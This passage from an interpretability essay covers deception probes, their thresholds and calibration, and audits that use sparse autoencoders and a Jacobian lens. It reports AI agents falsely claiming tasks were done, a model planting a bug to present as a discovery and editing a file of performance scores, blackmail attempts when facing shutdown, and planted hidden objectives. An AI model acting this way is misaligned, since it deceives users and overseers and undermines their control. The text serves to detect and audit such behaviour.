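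Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the leaky model reasons about concepts much as the other model does. On average, 4.3 of the five activations with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. But 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, and the unlabelled activations must account for at least part of the higher accuracy, which someone who reads only the 22 concepts would miss. He accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that the alternative is an equally partial explanation from a much less accurate model.

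Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, try to name the extra content instead. They train two SAEs on the vectors for a single concept, one for inputs where the model predicts that the concept is present and one for the rest. The vectors for "contains vegetables", for example, may yield separate features for onions and carrots. The researchers use a threshold to turn each feature into a new yes-or-no label, then train a new model on these labels.

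The new model estimates the general concept by averaging the highest probability among the sub-concepts of "vegetables present" with 1 minus the highest probability among the sub-concepts of "vegetables absent". If onions have a probability of 0.8, carrots 0.3 and the likeliest sub-concept of absence 0.1, the result is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. If a picture shows only leeks, and leeks have no sub-concept, both of the highest probabilities could be 0.1, and the result would be 0.5. Naming the sub-concepts makes some of the hidden content readable, but the estimate of the general concept now depends on how complete the list of sub-concepts is.

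### Cut-offs for continuous concepts

Size, colour and position vary continuously, so somebody has to choose a cut-off before a model can learn them as yes-or-no concepts. In the artificial datasets that Parisini and colleagues use, the cut-offs are mostly halfway along the scale. In one dataset, hues are numbered from 0 to 9 and the cut-off is between 4 and 5. Hues 9 and 0 are next to each other on a colour wheel, so this rule also puts those two neighbouring colours in different categories.

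The cut-off may also be in the wrong place for the task. Suppose the birds in some group are evenly spread between 40 and 60 centimetres in length, and annotators call those above 50 large. One species is always longer than 55 centimetres and the other is always shorter. A model given only the hard concept "large" can name the species correctly at most 75 per cent of the time. With a soft score that increases with length, it could be right every time.

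By the definition above, that score has a concepts-task leakage of 0.62, the same as in the example with two concepts. But it contains only the bird's length, which is what "large" describes. If the annotators had recorded length in centimetres, the same information wouldn't count as leakage. The measure can't distinguish a score that carries unrelated content from one that keeps finer detail about the concept that the annotators rounded away. Parisini and colleagues similarly recommend that a score's form match the annotations, and they consider an unbounded score reasonable for continuous concepts.

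Soft scores also do not distinguish uncertainty about a fact from a borderline case. A score of 0.5 for "large" could come from a blurred photograph of a huge bird or from a clear photograph of a bird that is 50 centimetres long. In the first case, the estimate of the bird's size is uncertain, and a better photograph would help. In the second, the model may represent the length accurately, and only the cut-off for "large" is in question. Rounding the score hides both kinds of gradation, while a model that reported length and uncertainty separately would distinguish them.

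### Binary features and hard concepts compared

Binary features and hard concept values both discard content that varies with strength and that no label mentions. Binary sparse coding does not change the original network, so whatever the features fail to describe still influences the network's output. A hard concept bottleneck, however, prevents the second part of the model from using such content, which makes the model less accurate if the content was useful.

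Leakage is also easier to measure than hidden content in an SAE, because a bottleneck model comes with true concept values for comparison and an SAE feature does not. Researchers could still measure how much better a feature's exact strength predicts the next token than its on/off state does. If the difference is near zero, the feature could be made binary with little loss.

That would help with a proposal by Quirke and colleagues to combine binary and continuous features in one dictionary. They suggest that the number of each might be learned during training, because some concepts suit discrete values and others suit continuous ones. The shape of the activations alone isn't enough to choose between the two, since the days of the week lie on a circle in Llama but seem to behave like seven separate states.

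## Setting a threshold for deception

A dictionary can keep some features continuous and make others binary, but a monitor that raises an alarm has to turn its score into a yes or a no. Probes did not always have to do this. Barez and colleagues describe a period from 2016 to 2019 when researchers used them to catalogue what activations contain, such as syntactic categories or sentence length. But somebody may use a deception probe's score to decide whether to block an answer or investigate a model.

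### A probe trained on two instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the training works. The researchers give the model a short factual statement twice, as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record activations at one layer but leave out the end of the statement, so the part they use, such as "The blue whale is the", isn't yet true or false. A logistic regression then learns to predict from these activations which instruction the model received. Ideally, it detects an intention to deceive rather than the falsity of a particular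 statement.

The test settings were more elaborate. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on inside information and then has to report to its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe ranked deceptive answers above honest ones with an area under the curve of 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

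### From a ranking to a threshold

Calculating a detection rate requires a threshold, although ranking answers does not. Lowering the threshold catches more deceptive answers but also flags more honest ones. In a step called calibration, researchers commonly run the probe on harmless answers and set the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of them exceed.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the Apollo study at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an apparent error in the calibration. The probe scores every token, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. The published code set the threshold at the top 1 per cent of tokens instead of the top 1 per cent of answers. If short answers tend to score high, the probe can then flag more than 1 per cent of harmless answers. Suppose the harmless text consists of 97 low-scoring answers of 500 tokens each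 and three high-scoring answers of 10 tokens each. The short answers contribute only 30 of the 48,530 tokens, so the threshold falls among the low scores, and the probe flags at least the three short answers, or 3 per cent. When Cooney and colleagues calibrated on whole answers, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. A probe might score 100 honest answers and 10 deceptive ones, ranking two of the honest answers above all the deceptive ones and the other 98 below them. The area under the ROC curve is then 0.98, but the probe catches none of the deceptive answers if we allow only one false alarm, and all of them if we allow two.

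In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine models act as agents on everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up a mailbox, and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority. A probe for false reports had an area under the curve of 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it caught only 19 per cent of the runs with false reports. It caught 57 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and all of them at 5 per cent.

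These figures rest on only 37 runs with false reports. The detection rate is per run, but the false-alarm rate is per turn. Since the runs averaged 16 turns, the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm is probably higher than the stated rate. The reports also came from Google's Gemini, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe can therefore detect only what a second model can gather from the transcript, not an intention that Gemini left unexpressed.

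### What an alarm is worth

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the results depend on how common deception is:

| Deceptive answers | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 500 | 900 | 91.3% |
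| 1 in 100 | 950 | 50 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |

In the last row, 8.7 per cent of the alarms are correct, or about one in twelve. With the corrected detection rate of 73.2 per cent, that share would drop only to 6.8 per cent, but the detector would miss 27 deceptive answers instead of 5. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Measuring such a low rate takes many thousands of harmless answers, all correctly labelled. If 1 in 1,000 answers in the "honest" set is really deceptive, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

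A logistic regression's output probability doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on the share of training examples that were deceptive. If half of them were, an output of 0.95 from a well-fitted regression means odds of 19 to 1 that an answer is deceptive. Where only 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 2 per cent.

The proportion of deceptive answers also varies between models. Among AgentDecept runs with a clear verdict, the judge found deception in 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. With the detector from the table, 97 per cent of alarms for Gemini would be correct, and all alarms for Claude would be false. Zhang and colleagues designed these tasks to create pressure, so deception is presumably rarer in ordinary use.

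### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has already put probes into service, though to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and not deception. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choose the threshold by putting a price on each kind of error. On the data they use for this choice, they minimise

(50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary requests + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

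Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms ten times as heavily as misses, because attacks are rare and they almost never want to flag an ordinary request. One more percentage point of false alarms is therefore acceptable only if it reduces misses by more than ten points. Suppose one threshold gives 1.5 per cent false alarms and misses 5 per cent of attacks, while a higher one gives 0.5 per cent false alarms and misses 12 per cent. The weighted average errors are 1.82 and 1.55 per cent, so the higher threshold is better. With equal weights, the lower one would be much better. In the final evaluation, false alarms on harmless questions about security, which resemble attacks, get a weight of only 2.

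Such a threshold is somebody's choice, like the 500-grain rule for heaps. But it is less arbitrary than that rule, because anyone who disputes it can say which weight they think is wrong and calculate the threshold that a different weight would give.

A threshold can also fail when the length of the text changes. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.1 per cent of short ordinary requests but 82 per cent of long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. This probe used the highest-scoring tokens, and a longer text offers more chances for a high score. A simple linear probe that averaged scores over all tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long texts. The probe the researchers selected averages scores over short windows of text and uses the highest average. It flagged 1.2 per cent of the long ordinary requests and missed 3 per cent of the long attacks.

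Deception probes have the same weakness. Cooney and colleagues trained their version of the Apollo probe separately for each model and tested it first on models that followed a prompt to lie. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. On models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, the median fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The area under the curve fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold calibrated on ordinary text barely separated the two.

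### What counts as deception

All these rates depend on someone having correctly sorted the test answers into deceptive and honest ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Whether an answer fits that definition depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which may not be clear from its words alone.

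Intent is one source of dispute. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be more like the opossum. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with the other party's beliefs. Smith and colleagues examined a case in which Gemma 3 27B was told that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and that it should reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. People who want to fool someone don't usually announce it, so the wrong letter may have been a compromise between refusing and following the format.

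Deception is even harder to classify in role-play. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security incident and has to answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but its reply also included stage directions about the agent's ramrod posture. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, although Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise.

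Sometimes the model may be mistaken. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had a very hard time getting it to drop the claim. They think the prompt really changed what Gemini "believes" about its identity. In that case, its claim to be Qwen is a sincere error, even though it gives a different answer without the prompt.

Definitions of lying and deception differ in whether they cover omissions. Many researchers define a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. In one AgentDecept task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but abandoned the removals the user had also requested. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. Each statement in the report could be true, so the report need not contain a lie under that definition. Zhang and colleagues classify it as concealment, which is one of their three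 kinds of deception, along with false claims and evasive wording.

"Deception" may also correspond to several things inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. They tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The probe trained on the standard pair had an average area under the curve of 0.69, the best single pair reached 0.72, and choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.80. The last figure is biased upward because the researchers chose each dataset's best pair after seeing the results. Some of the kinds also overlap, since the scores of probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms rose and fell together. When the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12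 of 16 cases.

### Uncertain scores and unsettled concepts

A score of 0.5 for "deceptive" can have the same two causes as a score of 0.5 for a "large" bird. There may be too little evidence to place the answer on either side of a clear line, or people may not have agreed where the line is. More data can help only with the first problem.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* contains an example of the first. Truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complied had an area under the curve near zero on deceptive contexts, which means they ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the final layer, so the information was still there, and the first probes failed because their training examples were too narrow.

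von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had to deal with both problems. They asked three models factual questions, once as ordinary assistants and once as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Before they could score a probe, they had to decide whether a flat-earther's false answer is a lie. They ruled that it is, because it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant. Their reason was practical: a user who reads a falsehood can suffer the same harm whatever caused it. This is an explication in Carnap's sense, and it departs from everyday use, since few people would call an actor a liar.

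With that rule in place, data could address the remaining failures. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes, and many did badly, especially when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction. Further tests suggested that the probes were responding to other properties that usually accompany truth, such as how likely an answer is or whether it complies with instructions. In one of these tests, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule that the wrong answer followed. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests. A simple linear probe passed all three when its training data included correct answers that conflicted with instructions. But adding more such examples could not have shown that the flat-earther's answer deserved the label.

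Whether a model believes what it denies is partly a question of fact. More transcripts of the same kind won't answer it, but a different experiment might. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model chose the feminine "allée", which suggests that the belief affected its output even outside the conversations in which it denied it. They also surveyed seven families of earlier models that others had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. If a probe fails to detect a lie in one of these models, the probe may have missed it or the model may not have been lying.

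Testing a deception detector also involves a circularity, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says means detecting a lie, so the test cases include only lies that some method can expose. Cooney's team selected their cases by reading the models' written reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was a language model that also read this reasoning.

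### Fixed rules and graded responses

The case for fixed rules is that other people can check them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a rule from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest answers and lies, that counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. Two auditors with the same transcripts should reach the same verdict without a theory of the model's goals. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare an agent's report with the log of its actions. One agent couldn't open a return label, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it to the user's friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. A company can enforce a ban on reports that contradict the log in this way. Fixing the rule in advance also makes it harder for a developer to explain away an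 embarrassing result.

A rule that is easy to check may miss what people care about. The rule from Liars' Bench covers only lies that somebody requested, but people worry most about models that deceive on their own initiative. AgentDecept's main requirement for a false claim is that it contradicts the log, so a claim by an agent that misread the log could also meet this requirement. Applying a rule also takes judgement. The judge in AgentDecept was a language model that voted three times on each run, and it reached no clear verdict on about 15 per cent of the runs by GPT-6 Astra.

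A single threshold discards information in a graded score, because an answer just below the line gets the same treatment as one far below it. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. The probe clears requests with low scores and flags those with high scores, and a larger language model classifies the rest. When 8 per cent of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. It also cost far less than sending every request to Gemini.

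For deception, the second stage could be a human reviewer. In the earlier case of 100,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, there were 1,094 alarms. If a higher threshold caught 40 of the deceptive answers with only 10 false alarms, the company could withhold those 50 answers at once, since 80 per cent of them would be deceptive. Reviewers would get the other 1,044 flagged answers, of which 55, or about one in 19, would be deceptive. Reviewers who nearly always find nothing may stop looking carefully. But a wrong referral takes some of a reviewer's time, while wrongly withholding an answer deprives a user of it, so it is reasonable to require much weaker evidence for referring an answer than for blocking it.

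Graded scores suit what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope for lie detectors, which is that they will be one useful tool among several. The researchers consider current methods far too unreliable for the strong hope, which is that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes.

It seems better to use both a graded score for the evidence and a written rule for the category. Unless somebody has decided whether omissions count, a reviewer who receives the playlist report can read the whole log and still not know whether to call the report deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to define which kinds of deception they are worried about before they choose a probe. A company that worries about hidden failures would include omissions and would then have to test its probe on them, because the probe's detection rate for outright lies is weak evidence of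 how many omissions it would catch.

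## Auditing a model with a list of features

A deception probe can detect only what somebody has defined in advance. An auditor also wants to find faults that nobody has thought of, and a complete list of what the model represents would be more useful for that. Elhage and colleagues set out this hope in their 2022 paper on superposition in toy networks.

### Checking every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for saying that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Behavioural tests can't provide these grounds, because the tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. If researchers could list all of a model's features, they could make claims about all of them. Elhage and colleagues considered this a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit don't exist in the model. A complete list would also help with "unknown unknowns",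 safety problems that nobody had thought to test for.

In a network without superposition, researchers could list the features by going through the neurons. With superposition, they first have to find the directions that represent features, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it is hard to know how many there are. They also thought a description that works only for a narrow range of text would not be enough, since a safety claim has to hold on unfamiliar inputs too.

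The plan relies on all three kinds of sharpness. The list has to be complete, the auditor has to be able to tell when a feature is on, and the feature's label has to be right. Even a small error rate matters when there are many features. By 2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million. If 99.9 per cent of the labels for that many features were right, 34,000 would still be wrong, and the auditor wouldn't know which.

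### Knowledge that no unit represents

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions the plan in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), arguing that it needs two assumptions. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents everything it uses, or nearly everything, as directions. The second is that a person can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation. Smith trains SAEs and accepts that many useful directions exist, but he doubts both assumptions.

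His example against the second is a loop counter, which tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has an exact role in the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who looks through the inputs on which it is high may never work out what it is. If a network has such a counter, an SAE might find its direction without anyone being able to label it.

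A label can also be too narrow. Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses and found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. When he looked at the inputs that activated these features most strongly across a large body of text, many of the features seemed to have a more specific role. An auditor who read only those inputs would miss the features' role in grammar.

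Smith challenges the first assumption using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *tacit representation*. A chess player may well have a mental picture of the board. But choosing a move on the mental board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so at some point the player must be disposed to move in certain ways without consulting a further representation. A network could likewise follow the rule for knights through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no unit that stands for the rule.

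AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, may choose one move over another because a long search gave the first a better expected result. The program records the choice, but it may not store the reasons for it anywhere. Bacteria similarly reproduce through many separate behaviours, without representing reproduction as a goal. If a language model's goals were like this, an auditor could read every feature without finding a goal that the model reliably acted on.

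This shows only that a list of features could miss a goal. AlphaZero's search is an ordinary program outside its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. Some forms of deception also seem hard to carry out tacitly. Adjusting a lie to what the listener knows probably requires some representation of the listener, while a habit of flattering users might not.

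Models can recall many facts for which researchers have found no feature, but the number of these facts is a poor guide to how many features a dictionary leaves out. Some take these facts as evidence that orders of magnitude more features remain to be found. Smith points out that this follows only if every fact needs its own unit.

### Finding one example and ruling out all others

How serious these objections are depends on whether auditors want, in Smith's words, "existence proofs or exhaustive guarantees". Suppose a feature is active when a model fabricates a software bug, and switching that feature off stops the fabrication. The auditor has found something worrying, even if most other labels in the dictionary are wrong.

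She could guarantee that the model never fabricates bugs only if every relevant feature were in the dictionary, were active whenever its content was present, and had a label she recognised. Feature absorption violates the second condition even for features as simple as a word's first letter. A search that finds nothing is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds something, and an audit shouldn't present the two with equal confidence.

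### SAEs against a simple probe

Even for finding examples, researchers need to know whether SAEs do better than methods that need less compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 for recognising harmful requests. They used 4,046 prompts to train classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's refusals, while some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

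An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an area under the curve of 0.999. SAEs did worse, although the researchers had expected them to do well. They reasoned that a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The best single SAE feature couldn't properly separate even the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 features could, and they also did well on similar prompts, but they were clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

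It is unclear why. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many features to detect it. The SAE might also have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and lowered the priority of research on improving them.

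Other tests gave mostly similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods when examples were scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, labels contained errors, or the test data differed from the training data. SAEs performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. Anthropic, however, found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

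The SAE did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before the main comparison, in which the linear probe outperformed the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults with simpler methods too, for example by looking at the texts to which a linear probe gave the highest scores.

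All these comparisons favour probes by giving them labelled training examples, which an auditor looking for unknown faults doesn't have. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and they saw Matryoshka SAEs as promising because these reduce absorption. But lower absorption doesn't by itself show that an SAE would match the probe on harmful requests.

### What the reconstruction error can hide

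To measure what the dictionary had lost, Smith and colleagues also trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. The second probe scored only 0.0018 lower on prompts similar to the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. If these are differences in the area under the curve, the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt that the probe ranks wrongly rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

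An SAE can look nearly lossless on familiar inputs and still lose information that matters on unfamiliar ones. The usual measure of reconstruction quality, the share of variance explained, doesn't reveal this. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100 and the SAE explains 95 per cent of it, leaving an error with a squared length of 5. A concept with strength 2, in a direction perpendicular to the rest of the activation, contributes 4 to the squared length. The SAE could omit this concept and still reach 95 per cent.

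Rare concepts are even easier to miss. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models have learned about several of them, though their names probably occur less than once in a million tokens. Omitting a concept of strength 2 that occurs once in a million tokens raises the SAE's average squared error by only 0.000004. Training therefore barely pushes the SAE to learn the concept, and an auditor cannot tell from the average error that it is missing. A model's plan for a rare situation could be just as rare.

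An auditor could train probes on the SAE's reconstruction error, but only for concepts she can name and label. If these probes found nothing, she would still know little about the rest of the error. A complete list of the SAE's features can therefore omit some of what the model represents.

### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method replaces learned features with the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

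To build the lens for a layer, the researchers work out how a tiny change in each number of the activation would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. The results form a table called a Jacobian. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

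Here h is the activation, J is the average table, norm is a rescaling step, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

Each token has one direction, so the list of units is finite and every unit has a name. But there are more tokens than dimensions, so many combinations of tokens can describe the same activation. As with an SAE, the researchers choose a combination with few active units, usually no more than 25, a limit they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

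Interventions suggest that the model uses these directions to reason. The lens shows "spider" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", though the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing the unspoken step worked in 70 per cent of 50 such prompts.

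The lens describes at most 10 per cent of the activation's variance, but that part can affect the model's answers far more than its size suggests. Gurnee and colleagues took the direction for a concept the model was representing, such as a sport, and split it into a part that lens words could describe and a remainder. The first part had only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Replacing it with the corresponding part for another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was replaced. An SAE that explains 93 per cent of the variance could therefore in principle miss nearly everything that determines what the model reports.

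### A character count outside the vocabulary

The lens also has large gaps. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line-breaking task again, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens while the model was continuing the text. Replacing any lens count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

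The model must have information about the length in both cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents such a count along a curve that researchers can find and change. A quantity can therefore be missing from a particular vocabulary even when the model represents it explicitly, rather than tacitly in Smith's sense. An auditor who saw no numbers in the lens and concluded that the model wasn't counting would be wrong.

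The researchers found a similar result with language. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues describe processing that bypasses the lens as automatic, and warn that a harmful behaviour could also become automatic if training reinforced it enough.

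The vocabulary has other limits. A concept without a single-token name may appear as several words, as "prompt injection" does, or not appear clearly at all. Even when all the right words appear, the lens doesn't show how they relate. The researchers can't make sense of some readings.

### Reading the lens in safety audits

Anthropic has applied the lens to transcripts from its safety evaluations. In one case, the model received false search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored the results without comment, while the lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Anthropic also discusses this case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a published report on the model's abilities and risks.

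Other cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, after failing to find a bug in some software, the model decided to add one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation".

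These readings fit the transcripts, but "fake" refers to someone else's attempt to deceive the model in the first case and to the model's preparations to deceive someone else in the second. The lens doesn't show who is faking what, so an alarm for this word would treat both cases alike. The auditor would still have to read the transcript to tell them apart.

A third use of "fake" occurred in a test where Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model recognised the situation as a test. To check this, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words of this kind. Afterwards, the model said it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

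This is better evidence than the words alone, because it shows that removing the directions changes the behaviour that their labels suggest it would. It also shows that good behaviour in a test can depend partly on recognising the test. But in most runs with the directions removed, the model still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers can test whether an audit detects a hidden fault by planting one. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model that the reward models used to score its answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model tried to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. In an audit game, teams then tried to discover this objective. Some had black-box access, meaning they could study only the model's responses, and others had white-box access,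 which included its internals.

Gurnee and colleagues later tried the J-lens on the same model. On ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the answer. They never appeared there in a version of the model without the planted objective. An older method, which applies the model's output table directly to earlier activations, found neither word in the trained model.

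This test was easier than the audit game because the researchers already knew which two words to look for. Most of the top words were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat". An auditor who didn't know the answer might have overlooked the two that mattered or been unable to guess the objective from them. The test shows that the lens provides a useful clue, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor would reach the right conclusion from it.

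The lens also distinguished a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks from an ordinary one. Words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared even when a user just asked for a function to check credit card numbers. But the signal was already strong after the model had trained on documents describing this kind of cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it. The words could therefore partly reflect what the model had learned about cheating, as well as an intention to cheat. Comparing the words with what the model does on the same tasks would help to separate the two.

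### What an audit report should state

Auditors should first report which vocabulary they used. For an SAE, that means the layer, the dictionary size, the training data and how the features got their labels. For the J-lens, it means the layers, the number of words considered and the list of suspicious words. It is best to fix that list in advance. With 25 words at each of ten layers, a 10,000-token transcript gives 2.5 million entries, and someone who searches them afterwards for anything sinister will probably find it. Applying the same list to harmless transcripts or an unaltered model shows how often it raises false alarms.

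The report should also include a measure of how much the vocabulary covers. The share of variance an SAE explains is not enough on its own, so the report should add how much worse probes perform on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, especially for unfamiliar inputs. It should weight label scores by how often each feature is active, because a few very common features that nobody can interpret may barely change a plain average.

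A claim that something is absent also depends on what the tests cover. Zero blackmail attempts in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence and if the runs are independent. The result also applies only to situations like those in the test. A report could also state how many planted faults the same method finds in models like the one from the audit game. If it finds six out of ten, a clean result on a new model is only modestly reassuring. Such a figure would help prevent false confidence from partial understanding, which Barez and colleagues list as a risk of interpretability.

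The report should list borderline findings separately because a yes-or-no summary hides them. Gurnee and colleagues count a word as present if it is among the top 5, 10, 20 or 25, depending on the experiment, so a word at rank 24 counts as present only under the top-25 threshold. The auditors should give the rank or strength, say whether a stricter or looser threshold would change the conclusion, and separate weak evidence from disagreement about what the finding means. For example, if "fake" appears strongly but could refer to either the test or the model's own answer, lowering the threshold won't show which it refers to.

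Finally, auditors should repeat the analysis with a different dictionary and check whether they reach the same conclusion. The features may differ, since SAEs often divide the same activations differently. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for concealing an error, while another spreads the same content over five. If both identify the same transcripts, and removing that content stops the concealment in both cases, the conclusion depends little on how either SAE divided the activations. If only one dictionary supports the conclusion, the report should say so and treat it as a lead for further tests. Failure to confirm the finding with the second dictionary isn't enough to clear the model, because that dictionary may have missed something real.
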